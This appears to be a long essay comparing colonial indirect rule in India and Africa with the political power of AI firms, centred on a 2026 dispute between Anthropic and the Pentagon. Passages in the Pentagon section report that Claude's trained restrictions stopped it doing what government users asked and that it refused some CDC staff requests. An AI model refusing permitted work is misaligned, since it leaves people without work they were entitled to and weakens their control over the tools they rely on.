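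Iyer puts more weight on the threat of removal. Between 1858 and 1947, the British deposed a ruler in 21 of the 71 princely states in the data, usually replacing him with a relative. They claimed the right to intervene against abuses that threatened disorder, so a prince had reason to avoid provoking widespread protest. A landlord, by contrast, was safe as long as he paid his tax. Myerson argued that colonial protection freed rulers from the danger of revolt, but in the princely states the risk of being deposed may have restored some of that pressure.

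States where the British had deposed a ruler had no clear advantage over British districts in later years. This suggests that the quality of a prince's government mattered, but it does not prove that the threat of removal made princes govern well. Every prince faced that threat, so Iyer could not compare them with princes who were safe from it. Landlords are a poor substitute for such princes, because they had no state to run and no general duty to build schools.

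Princes also stayed in office much longer than British officials. A typical state had four or five rulers between 1858 and 1947, while British India had 24 governors-general. In 1936, two-thirds of British India's district officers had been in their posts for less than a year. An official who performed badly could usually expect a transfer. A prince was more likely to rule long enough to see the benefits of a school or road. Some states promoted education early. Travancore announced free primary education in 1817, and Baroda introduced compulsory schooling in 1892, 28 years before the British passed a similar law in the neighbouring Central Provinces.

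Removing intermediaries can make things worse when the dominant power removes them for the wrong failure. In the Congo, a chief who protected his village from the rubber quota risked prison or death. The revenue contractors in Bengal before the famine of 1770 were in a similar position. In both places, pressure from above gave intermediaries a reason to take more from the people below them.

The dominant power's demands therefore mattered at least as much as how easily it could dismiss someone. After paying tribute, the princely states of the 1890s had about 3.2 rupees per person to spend, compared with 2.7 in British India. Higher revenue alone does not explain their better facilities, since Iyer's estimates hardly changed after accounting for it. But a prince could spend most of what he raised on his own state. The rubber companies wanted as much rubber as possible in a short time and invested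 almost nothing where they collected it.

The best explanation is that indirect rule did least harm where the intermediary could lose his position for governing badly and the dominant power left him the means to govern. Competition could help by giving local people another way to remove a bad ruler. Four studies of such different places can't establish a general rule, but this explanation fits them better than the idea that indirect rule was inherently good or bad.

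### The people who lived under it

Comparisons between two kinds of colonial rule can't show how people would have fared if they had never been colonized, as Iyer acknowledges for India. A better result under one kind may only mean that it did less harm, as with Gueyap Kounga's finding on trust in Cameroon's chiefs.

Later outcomes can also give a misleading picture of life at the time. Before independence, farm yields in British India were higher in landlord districts, but yields don't show how much of the harvest the cultivators kept.

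The same problem arises with the princely states, which raised 38 per cent more revenue per person than British India in the 1890s. By 1911, their literacy rate was about 3 percentage points higher than that of comparable British districts, but only about 5 per cent of Indians could read and write. Most people who paid the higher taxes never learned to read, and they did not benefit from the roads their grandchildren used in 1981.

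Averages for a chiefdom also hide differences among its people. In Sierra Leone in 1923, about 15 per cent of the protectorate's population lived in servitude, and chiefs often owned many slaves. The British did not outlaw domestic slavery there until 1928. Counting ruling families and measuring literacy a century later reveals very little about a slave's life under a particular chief.

In Congo, an estimated 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. The surveys of 2007 and 2014 could measure schooling and wealth only among the descendants of survivors and people who had moved in later. Roger Casement, a British consul who investigated the atrocities, recorded survivors' testimony. One witness was a child when sentries came to the village over rubber. They tied the witness's father to a tree and shot him, cut off the mother's hands, and killed her two days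 later.

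## How stable was indirect rule, and what ended it?

Indirect rule could last for generations, whether or not people did well under it, but it could also collapse within a few years. Its stability can be judged by how long an arrangement lasted, how often the dominant power needed force to maintain it, and what happened after that power left.

| Place | Period of indirect rule | Years | How it ended |
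|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 1765–1772 | 7 | The East India Company took over tax collection |
| Awadh | 1765–1856 | 91 | The Company annexed the state |
| Hyderabad | 1798–1947 | 149 | The British left India |
| Buganda | 1900–1962 | 62 | Uganda became independent |
| Sokoto | 1903–1960 | 57 | Nigeria became independent |

Indirect rule could last a long time even when rulers changed often. *Continuity or Change?* found that most ruling lines in British Africa survived until independence. But individual rulers there and in India's princely states were less secure.

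Nobody has counted how often the British used force to maintain these arrangements, but the cost of that force appears in Northern Nigeria's early budgets. Perham reports that the colonial army, the West African Frontier Force, was the largest single expense in the first ten years, at £120,000 to £200,000 a year. In that time, the government's total spending rose from about £250,000 to £500,000 a year.

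### The annexation of Awadh

In February 1856, Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, annexed Awadh on the grounds that its king, Wajid Ali Shah, had misgoverned it. The king refused to sign a treaty giving up his powers, but the Company took over anyway. The Company thought it could now do better without an intermediary, as did the armed groups in Congo that gradually took over the work of village chiefs.

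The Company had probably contributed to the misgovernment. It had taken half of Awadh's territory in 1801, and its military protection gave the rulers less reason to listen to their subjects. The Company also stood to gain Awadh's revenue, so British accounts of the king's failings were not neutral.

Many of the sepoys (Indian soldiers) in the Company's Bengal army came from Awadh. In May 1857, sepoys mutinied at Meerut, near Delhi. Within three weeks, the garrison at Lucknow, Awadh's capital, had mutinied too. The rebels crowned one of the king's young sons and besieged the British in the Residency, the compound from which Residents had supervised the state. The British did not retake the city until March 1858.

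Rudrangshu Mukherjee's *The Rebellion in Awadh, 1857-58* (1980) explains why the revolt spread from the army to the countryside. Before the annexation, peasants and talukdars, the large landholders, had depended on each other. The first British tax settlement, in 1856–57, destroyed this relationship by taking land from talukdars and setting taxes too high. Together with the removal of the king, it turned much of the countryside against the British.

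Scootle's *Disaffection*, a short teaching text, points out that Bengal and the south, which the British had held much longer, did not revolt. The most dangerous time therefore seems to have been soon after the British removed a ruler, when his supporters had lost their positions and few people had yet gained from the new government. But annexation did not always lead to revolt. The Company had annexed Punjab only in 1849, and in 1857 most of the province stayed quiet and supplied soldiers to fight the rebels.

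### The promise to the princes

The revolt ended the Company's rule in India but not indirect rule. Parliament had regulated the Company since 1773, and in August 1858 it transferred the government of India to the Crown. The queen announced the change in a proclamation that Milestone Documents' *Queen Victoria* describes as essentially a diplomatic document. In it, she accepted the Company's treaties with the princes and assured them, "We desire no extension of our present territorial possessions".

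The British had good reason to make this promise. Most princes had stayed loyal or neutral in 1857, and Lord Canning, Dalhousie's successor, called their states "breakwaters to the storm". Canning gave princes written guarantees that they could adopt an heir, which ended Dalhousie's policy. According to Shivaji Mukherjee's *Colonial Origins of Maoist Insurgency in India* (2013), a later governor-general, John Lawrence, used Canning's policy to turn some landlords' estates in central India into princely states. In 1881 the British even returned Mysore to its royal family after governing it themselves for fifty years.

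The promise protected the states better than it protected individual princes. The British continued to depose rulers, but they usually left the state in place. This made the system last longer, but it also made the princes' security depend on a single government keeping its promise.

### Revolts at Satiru and Bussa

Early in 1906, a revolt broke out at Satiru, a village near Sokoto, in the name of the Mahdi, a divinely guided leader whom many Muslims expected to end injustice. Many of the rebels were runaway slaves and poor farmers, and they opposed the emirs as well as the British. They destroyed a small British force and killed both political officers in the province.

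The emirs had an excellent opportunity to rebel, because the government was short of officers and its only available troops were far away, dealing with another outbreak. But according to Perham, the sultan of Sokoto sent his own forces against the rebels, the emir of Bauchi executed a local Mahdi, and the rulers of Kano, Zaria and Nupe declared their loyalty or offered troops. The emir of Gando promised to help the rebels if they succeeded. Only the emir of Hadeija openly defied the British, who defeated him after severe street fighting. When British troops reached Satiru in March, they killed perhaps 2,000 people and destroyed the village.

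Perham did not believe that the emirs had become attached to the British in three or four years. They had seen Kano fall, and they needed British support against their own subjects. The sultan, Marafa, had already doubted his subjects' loyalty in 1903, and the revolt by runaway slaves and farmers at Satiru threatened him at least as much as it threatened the British. Satiru shows how a shared danger could hold the system together while the troops were away, though the emir of Gando was evidently waiting to see who would win.

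In Bussa, a small emirate on the Niger, the British provoked a revolt by removing the intermediary. Officials thought the emir, Kitoro Gani, was too weak to collect taxes or supply labourers for the railways. They reorganised his emirate, deposed him, raised taxes and put a former royal adviser called Turaki in charge of a new native administration. About three months later, in June 1915, some 600 men armed with bows and arrows occupied the town under a local prince, Sabukki. They killed about half the members of the administration, and the rest fled.

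The revolt alarmed the British because many of their troops were fighting the Germans in Cameroon. But a small force of soldiers and police retook Bussa without losing anyone, and fired only about 150 shots. Sabukki escaped into French territory.

The British had replaced a ruler who could not deliver taxes with one whom many people rejected. A few soldiers were enough to correct the mistake, but without them the new administration would have collapsed. Troops also ended the Women's War of 1929.

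### The exile of the Kabaka

In 1953 the British removed the king of Buganda but were unable to replace him. The crisis began in June, when Oliver Lyttelton, the British Colonial Secretary, suggested in a speech that Britain's East African territories might one day form a federation. Many people in Buganda feared that this would put them under Kenya's white settlers. The king, or Kabaka, Mutesa II, asked for Buganda to become independent separately from the rest of Uganda. The governor, Andrew Cohen, refused because he wanted to build a single Ugandan state. When Mutesa would not promise to cooperate, Cohen withdrew British recognition from him and, on 30 November, put him on a plane to London.

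In 1897 the British had deposed Mutesa's grandfather, Mwanga, after he rebelled, and the leading chiefs had accepted Mwanga's infant son as king. This time the members of the Lukiiko, Buganda's parliament, refused to choose a successor. People mourned the Kabaka publicly, and his supporters organised a trade boycott. In November 1954, Uganda's High Court ruled that the government had relied on the wrong clause of its 1900 agreement with Buganda.

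Mutesa returned in October 1955, more popular than when he had left. He had to accept a new agreement that made him a constitutional monarch and made ministers responsible for governing Buganda, but the British could not get any agreement without bringing him back. Cohen could have put down an armed revolt, but soldiers were little use when Buganda's parliament refused to elect another king.

Kabaka Mutesa's popularity did not protect him after Uganda became independent in 1962. In 1963 he became president, a largely ceremonial post, while Milton Obote governed as prime minister. In 1966 Obote seized the presidency and sent the army to attack the palace. Mutesa fled to London and died there three years later. Obote abolished Uganda's kingdoms in 1967. A later government restored them in 1993 but gave the kings no power to govern.

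### The end of the princely states

The British government decided in 1946 that its rights over the Indian princes would lapse at independence and not pass to its successors. More than 550 states could then legally choose their own future, but few had an army that could defend them, and most lay inside or beside the new India.

Vallabhbhai Patel, the Indian minister responsible for the princely states, at first asked the princes to give up only defence, foreign affairs and communications. Britain had already controlled most of these areas, so the offer looked like indirect rule under a new dominant power. Nearly all the princes within India's borders had accepted by 15 August 1947, the day of independence. But Patel soon pressed them to merge their states with neighbouring provinces or with one another. By 1950 they had given up their governments in return for pensions and the right to keep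 their titles. Parliament abolished the pensions in 1971.

A few states did not join on time. Kashmir's ruler delayed until armed tribesmen from Pakistan invaded in October 1947. His decision to join India then led to a war between India and Pakistan.

Hyderabad was the hardest case inside India. It was about the size of Great Britain and had some 16 million people, most of them Hindus. Its Muslim ruler, the Nizam, wanted independence. In November 1947 he and the Indian government agreed to leave their existing relations unchanged for a year, but neither side trusted the other. The Razakars, a militia that supported independence, attacked villagers and political opponents. In Telangana, the eastern part of the state, communists were leading an armed peasant revolt against landlords.

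Indian troops invaded Hyderabad on 13 September 1948, and the Nizam surrendered within five days. Much of the killing came afterwards, as soldiers and local Hindus attacked Muslims. An official mission that toured the state estimated that between 27,000 and 40,000 people had died, but the government did not publish the mission's report.

The Nizam's weakness went back to the subsidiary alliance of 1798, which had kept his family on the throne for a century and a half but made Hyderabad depend on the British for its defence. When the British left, the Nizam had neither a strong army nor the support of most of his subjects.

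British officials in Nigeria had expected much more time. Perham wrote in 1937 that the day of parliamentary government would be "very distant", and in her introduction to the 1962 reprint she recalled an atmosphere of "almost unlimited time". She had not foreseen that the Second World War would weaken Britain's hold so quickly, or that political parties led by Western-educated Nigerians would take over the central government.

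The emirs kept their thrones at independence in 1960, but Nigerian governments could now depose them. The northern regional government forced the emir of Kano to abdicate in 1963, and a military government deposed the sultan of Sokoto in 1996.

### Civil war after independence

Colonial rule also affected which ethnic groups entered government at independence. *Who Inherits the State?* (Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman, 2016) tested whether groups with a share of power were less likely to rebel. Simply comparing groups in and out of government can mislead, because leaders may include a group because they fear it will rebel. That group might still be more likely to rebel than others, which would hide any calming effect of including it.

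To get around this, Wucherpfennig and colleagues used a difference between the British and French empires to separate the effect of inclusion in government from that of a group's readiness to fight. The British more often ruled through traditional leaders, so even groups far from the coast kept leaders who could claim a place in government at independence. The French had weakened such leaders, and remote groups in their colonies had less chance of a place. Among 167 groups in Africa and Asia, the study found that inclusion reduced conflict by more than earlier studies had suggested.

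This method works only if the combination of location and British rule affected conflict solely through inclusion. A later article, *Pre-Colonial and Colonial Origins of Inclusive Peace* (Wucherpfennig and Cederman, 2022), repeated the analysis for 111 African groups, using whether a group had its own state before colonisation instead of its distance from the coast. Groups that had once had a state were significantly more likely to enter the first government after independence in former British colonies, but a precolonial state made no clear difference in former French colonies.

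By a simple estimate, inclusion had almost no effect on conflict among these 111 groups, but the corrected estimate was about eight times as large. If a group had a 30 per cent chance of conflict when excluded from government, including it would lower the chance to about 25 per cent on the simple estimate and about 3 per cent on the corrected one. The sample is small, so the corrected figure could be as high as 20 per cent within the margin of error. Wucherpfennig and Cederman regard the result as preliminary.

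These studies test the effect of sharing power, and indirect rule matters only as a possible cause of it. That link is disputed. Another political scientist, McAlexander, compared British colonies in 2020 and found that more indirect rule did not help remote groups get into government. He attributed the difference between the empires to what they did during decolonisation. Wucherpfennig and Cederman reply that he used an average for each colony, which cannot show which groups the British ruled indirectly. The objection is fair, but it does not prove their own account of how groups gained power.

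Lange, Jeong and Amasyali (2021), in *The colonial origins of ethnic warfare*, measured indirect rule by the share of court cases that customary courts heard. They studied 50 former British and French colonies, which had 63 outbreaks of ethnic civil war between independence and 2010. A fairly large increase in indirect rule (one standard deviation) was associated with 24 to 60 per cent lower odds of war, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. The 24 per cent estimate is not statistically significant. The study scored every French colony as zero because the French had no equivalent courts. Its results are correlations and do not establish that indirect rule made war less likely.

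Lange and colleagues also describe places where indirect rule seems to have made war more likely. In northern Myanmar and north-eastern India, the British ruled some minorities indirectly and their larger neighbours more directly. After independence, new governments tried to reduce the minorities' autonomy, and civil wars followed.

In the same data, the odds of an ethnic war at independence were about three and a half times as high in former British colonies as in former French ones. The gap then narrowed and, on these estimates, closed after about 26 years. Some researchers think France prevented civil wars until the 1990s by continuing to intervene in its former colonies, which would mean that peace there still depended partly on an outside power.

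### Princely rule and India's Maoists

India's Maoist insurgency, which began in 1967, was for many years one of the country's most serious internal conflicts. The rebels were strongest in parts of the centre and east. Shivaji Mukherjee argues that two kinds of indirect rule created conditions that favoured them. In princely areas such as Bastar, now in Chhattisgarh, and Telangana, governments built few institutions and neglected tribal people. In Bihar and nearby areas, the British relied on landlords, which left a weak administration and great inequality of land and caste.

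Mukherjee's 2013 paper tests this across India's districts. It uses Home Ministry data on Maoist control rather than violence, because rebels who firmly control a district may have little need to fight there. The analysis adjusts for factors such as poverty, terrain, land inequality and the share of tribal people.

The British might have left princes the districts hardest to govern, so the paper also looks for princely states that arose for reasons unrelated to local conditions. When Britain fought major wars in Europe, it had less money for India and tended to make treaties with rulers on the frontier of its territory instead of annexing their states. Lawrence's conversion of landlords' estates in central India is another test, because his policy responded to the revolt of 1857, which had not reached that area. With both methods, Mukherjee found that princely rule made Maoist control more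 likely. The effect of landlord rule was not always statistically significant.

Mukherjee (2018) attributes the pattern to ethnic inequality and a weak state. A later book, *Colonial Institutions and Civil War* (2021), compares constituencies within Chhattisgarh and finds more Maoist control in former princely areas. The Maoists failed to establish themselves in Raipur and Bilaspur, which the British had ruled directly and which were more developed.

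In *Conquest and Conflict*, Verghese and Teitelbaum (2019) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that across 589 districts from 1980 to 2011, the rebellion was stronger where British influence had been greater, even among former princely states. They suggest that British rule made landholding more unequal, discriminated against low-caste and tribal people, and left upper castes in control of the administration.

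Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies classify landlord districts. Mukherjee counts them as indirectly ruled, but they were legally part of British India, so a measure of British influence would probably rank them high. The studies also cover different stages of the insurgency. Mukherjee tries to explain where the Maoists first gained control in the 1980s and 1990s, while Verghese and Teitelbaum include years after 2004, when the movement spread far beyond those areas.

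Princely rule may well have helped the Maoists in places like Bastar, but it was not enough on its own to cause an insurgency. Princes had also governed most of Rajasthan, in the north-west, but the Maoists never became strong there. Insurgency probably depended less on whether a district had once had a prince than on how he had governed and whether tribal people had lost land or forests.

### How far stability depended on outside force

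In all five places in the table, indirect rule ended when the dominant power took over or left. No local ruler or popular revolt overthrew it, although nationalist movements helped persuade the British to leave India and Africa. While the British stayed, they seldom needed many soldiers, because most rulers and subjects expected them to win in the end. The system was therefore stable against threats from local rulers and subjects, but only while they expected this.

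Local rulers had some strength of their own. The emirs helped to contain the Satiru revolt, and the people of Buganda forced a governor to bring back their king, the Kabaka. The surveys in Cameroon found that many former subjects still respect chiefs today. But respect did not preserve a ruler's power to govern once his protector had left and a new government wanted that power for itself. The Indian princes lost theirs within about three years of independence, and the Kabaka lost his within four.

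## How far does the comparison with an AI firm hold?

Unlike colonial rulers, AI firms have no armies to fall back on, so writers who compare the two have to explain why a government would do what a firm wanted. Their explanations differ, partly because the writers are making different claims.

### What the writers claim

In "The AI Raj", a 2025 essay that The Jackpot's *The AI Raj* excerpts at length, Stanger argues that technology firms are taking over public functions as the East India Company did, and that each gain in efficiency becomes the reason for the next transfer of authority. The Company took 165 years from its charter to gain control of Bengal's taxes. Stanger thinks firms can now take over public functions in months, because they can change software overnight while a congressional inquiry may last for years. A summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists three routes to this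 authority: control of information systems, the use of critical infrastructure as a weapon, and cryptocurrency that escapes public accountability.

The essay's main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk ran for President Donald Trump in 2025. Its staff began with access to federal payment systems, and within weeks there were reports that they could alter government databases, including Social Security records. But Musk's access depended on a post that the president had given him and could take away. He was more like a royal favourite than a Resident, whose authority came from a power outside the court.

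Dalrymple is more concerned with what a powerful company does to its own country. The historian's New York Times essay of August 2026, reprinted in DT Next, describes how the Company bought influence in the House of Commons, where about 40 per cent of members owned its shares. After rescuing the Company in 1773, Parliament passed the Tea Act to help it sell its surplus tea in America. Dalrymple writes that this law lost Britain thirteen colonies. This overstates the law's role, since the colonists had been protesting against British taxes since the 1760s, but Parliament did write it to solve one company's problem. Dalrymple sees American technology firms gaining similar political influence. Musk spent $290 million on the 2024 elections, and the largest firms employ about one federal lobbyist for every two members of Congress.

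*The Invisible Charter* is about countries that buy AI from abroad. In its account, a country first relies on a foreign firm for technical work, the firm then gains the power to set norms, and the country finally loses "cognitive sovereignty", the ability to think and decide for itself. The paper proposes fairer access to computing power, compulsory disclosure of how AI systems behave, and guarantees that customers can leave.

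Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, described a scenario closer to indirect rule in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. In it, the United States still holds elections, but the parties use AI systems run by large technology companies to help choose their candidates. The systems favour people who approve of what the companies are doing. Voters are getting richer, but few have jobs, so they support whichever candidate promises the best state payments. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and what the country invests in, and shapes what people believe.

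Hadshar was describing a possible future. She said that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect some concentration of power, but within the historical range. A firm's defeat by the American government in 2026 would therefore be evidence against the idea that firms already govern the United States, but much weaker evidence about Hadshar's scenario or about a small country with no AI industry.

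### An objection from the history of empires

The historian Quinn Slobodian doubts that calling technology firms empires helps to explain them, and sees the word as mostly an expression of outrage. In *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter, he argues that many of the firms' critics use "empire" to mean centralised and overwhelming rule, which describes a nation state better. Real empires delegated much of the work of governing to local authorities and middlemen.

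Slobodian also points to differences between colonial subjects and app users. People under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas people often don't know that a firm is collecting their data. Users also enjoy these services. More than half of Americans own part of the technology industry through shares or pension funds, so many of the people whose data the firms collect also share in the profits.

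The objection is a fair criticism of much of the writing about digital empires, but it weakens a comparison with indirect rule less, because indirect rule was based on delegation. It also overstates how visible colonial power was under that system, since Lugard wanted the tax to look like the emir's. But Slobodian's point does set a higher standard of proof, and anyone who says that a firm rules indirectly should be able to name the intermediary and show what the firm can make it do.

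In the strongest colonial cases, the dominant power could make an intermediary do a great deal because it commanded the army, appointed and removed rulers, controlled the revenue, kept rivals out, and was not subject to the intermediary's law. A 2026 dispute between an AI firm and the Pentagon gives evidence on all five points.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic is a frontier AI firm whose main product is the Claude family of models. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target by itself. In late 2025, the department asked Anthropic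 to permit "all lawful uses". The firm gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

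The department then issued formal designations under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the firm for criticising it. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat.

A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took nearly the opposite view of the government's motives in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026. Two of the three judges found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. They also accepted that Claude posed a risk, because the restrictions Anthropic trains into it had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

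The wording of the two laws may explain part of the split. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The third judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

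Neither court gave Anthropic a right to keep the government as a customer. Lin's order stopped the government from punishing the firm but still allowed the government to end the firm's contracts lawfully. A nawab of Bengal had no comparable way to dismiss the Company.

### Armed force

The Company's officers commanded the troops that protected an Indian prince, and could turn them against him. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic had a weaker version of this power. Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned in a memorandum that the firm might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

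Lin found no evidence that it could. Once the department or a contractor had installed Anthropic's model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users asked it. Outside cloud companies and the department tested each new model before approving it. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

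A firm can still keep some control by training a model to refuse certain tasks before handing it over. In 2025, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

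Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government's case, makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He writes that the military faces uncertainty when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful uses of it. As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the firm in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions.

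If Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement would have resembled an emir's need for the governor's approval. But it covered only two uses of one product, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other part in military decisions. The department could also reject the firm's terms, and did, whereas an emir could not refuse the governor's terms and find another protector.

Dalrymple thinks technology firms are acquiring military power without raising troops. Palantir, a data analysis company, has a $1.3 billion contract for the Pentagon's AI targeting programme. In June 2025, the US Army commissioned senior executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. The commissions give the executives access and probably influence, but also place them under the Army's command.

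### Choosing who governs

The British could appoint and remove emirs, but no AI firm can dismiss an American president or a cabinet minister. In 2026 the president tried to dismiss an AI firm.

Firms and their owners spend heavily on elections, but spending does not give them the control a Resident had over who filled a vacant throne. A candidate who takes a firm's money still needs votes, and can turn against the firm after winning. Hadshar's scenario would bring firms closer to the colonial power because they would act before the public voted. Tibenderana argued that the British in Sokoto chose emirs from men with genuine traditional claims. Similarly, every candidate on an American ballot could be legally qualified and genuinely popular, while people the firms disliked never reached the ballot.

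For now, voters can make politicians more afraid of them than of the firms. The clearest case is opposition to data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI depends on. Dalrymple reports that organised local opposition blocked or delayed 75 major projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. In a Gallup poll, more than seven in ten people did not want a data centre built near their homes. Dalrymple also thinks anger about electricity bills, which data centres had helped to push up, contributed to Democratic victories in Virginia, Georgia and New Jersey.

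This opposition affects something the firms badly need. We may not learn much from it about less visible decisions, such as which AI system a ministry uses to write its forecasts, because people notice a building at the end of their road more easily than a change in the advice their government receives.

### Revenue

In Bengal, the Company collected the taxes and paid the nawab an allowance. The American government, by contrast, mostly pays AI firms. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years, and it gave OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. Anthropic told the court in California that the government's measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The government did not dispute this.

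Dalrymple stresses the size of the firms and compares the chip maker Nvidia with Germany. Investors value Nvidia at more than $5 trillion, about as much as the German economy produces in a year. But that valuation is the price of the whole company, so the comparison does not show that Nvidia has a country's income to spend. A better measure is the Company's spending in Britain, which Dalrymple puts at around £8.5 million a year at the end of the eighteenth century, a quarter of what the British government spent.

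A firm can affect a government's finances without collecting its taxes. Parliament rescued the Company partly because its shares had become important to public credit. If pensions and tax receipts came to depend on a few AI firms, a government might protect those firms from regulation or failure for the same reason. The share ownership Slobodian points to makes this more likely, because millions of voters would lose money if the firms did badly. This seems to be the strongest part of Dalrymple's argument, although such a government would share the firms' interests rather than live on an allowance from them.

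### Rivals

The Company's treaties stopped Indian rulers from making alliances with its competitors. Without such a rule, a prince could have threatened to hire French officers whenever the Company asked for too much.

The American government could make this kind of threat. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", and that none of them had raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon as the department was cutting ties with Anthropic.

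Changing supplier still took time. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep providing it during that time. In April, when Anthropic announced a more powerful model called Mythos, senior White House officials met the firm to discuss working together. News reports suggested that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos. So a firm with an outstanding product can keep some influence even over a government that has tried to ban it.

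Stanger points out that Anthropic also decided who received Mythos, offering it to about 50 partners instead of releasing it to everyone. Stanger accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one private company made the decision without any public process. A developer with a long lead could use the same freedom to reward friendly governments and leave others behind.

Competition weakens this power as long as rival firms have models of similar quality and set different conditions. Hegseth's threat depended on both. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two restrictions, he could not have escaped them by changing supplier, although he could still have tried to compel one of the developers by law. Stanger adds that a person who has used one AI system for months cannot take that history to another provider. If the same is true of a ministry, the best time to compare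 suppliers is before it rebuilds its work around one of them.

### The intermediary's law

The nawab's officials could not discipline the Company's employees, and an emir's courts had no authority over Europeans. American technology firms have no such immunity at home. Dalrymple notes that to settle a lawsuit by 47 states and other American jurisdictions, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change how its platforms work. Anthropic also had to argue its case before judges it had no part in choosing.

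China has gone further. In October 2020, Jack Ma, a co-founder of the technology company Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators. Days later, the authorities stopped the sale of shares in Ant Group, his financial business, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest of its kind in history. They later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion.

A firm that must obey the law may still help to write it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test powerful AI models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates stockbrokers and is paid for by them. Within days, the White House was reportedly considering a similar plan. Stanger thinks the proposal is much better than improvised intervention but expects it to fail as a check on the firms.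 Facebook spent more than $200 million on an independent Oversight Board, then rewrote its rules on speech in January 2025 without consulting the board.

The White House had already chosen a less public approach. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Officials showed the detailed terms privately to a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and do not plan to publish them.

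Under an arrangement like this, it is hard to say which side is the intermediary. The government gets an early look at the models and the firms get a say in the rules, while the public gets neither. Slobodian cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford for the similar point that the "digital empires" of America, Europe and China already combine corporate and government power. Such an arrangement would be a partnership between a government and its firms, and controlling the firms would not necessarily return power to the public.

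Hadshar also sees that closer government oversight could stop an AI company from seizing power but could help officials abuse theirs. The Anthropic dispute could illustrate either risk. Hegseth accused the firm of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. To people more worried about surveillance, the firm was one of the few obstacles in the government's way. Dalrymple notes that Parliament stepped in to restrain a company's violence in 1773, whereas in 2026 the US government wanted a company to remove restraints it had placed on itself.

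### When a supplier can do some of the work of force

On these five tests, an AI firm in its own country looks much weaker than the Company in Bengal. One reply is that a government may obey a supplier it cannot do without, even if the supplier has no soldiers. Dalrymple's example is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's company SpaceX.

After Russian strikes destroyed much of Ukraine's communications network in 2022, its army came to depend on SpaceX's Starlink to fly drones, direct artillery and talk to troops at the front. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, called it the blood of the country's communications. Later that year, Musk declined to provide coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea because he thought an attack there might widen the war. His refusal reportedly thwarted a Ukrainian naval drone operation. By Dalrymple's account, SpaceX has restricted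 military uses of Starlink at other times too.

This does resemble a subsidiary alliance in one respect. The Nizam of Hyderabad relied on troops whom he did not command and could not use against the Company's wishes. Musk similarly decided where the network that Ukraine relied on would work, and he could deny service without threatening anyone, by leaving it off.

The resemblance is limited because the Company could use its troops to depose a ruler, while a satellite operator can only cut off service. Musk could prevent an operation near Crimea, but Dalrymple does not suggest that Musk could order one elsewhere, choose Ukraine's ministers or set its taxes. A supplier begins to rule indirectly when it can threaten withdrawal to get its way on matters that have little to do with its product. The Company did this when it used Awadh's unpaid military bills to take half of its territory.

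Starlink is also a much stronger case than Claude was at the Pentagon. Ukraine needed the service every day, had no adequate substitute and could not keep it running without SpaceX. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude it had already delivered. Dalrymple reports that SpaceX launched about three-quarters of everything that went into orbit in 2025 and owns nearly two-thirds of all working satellites. Chinese organisations plan two networks totalling more than 27,000 satellites. These could eventually give some countries an alternative, but those countries would then depend on China.

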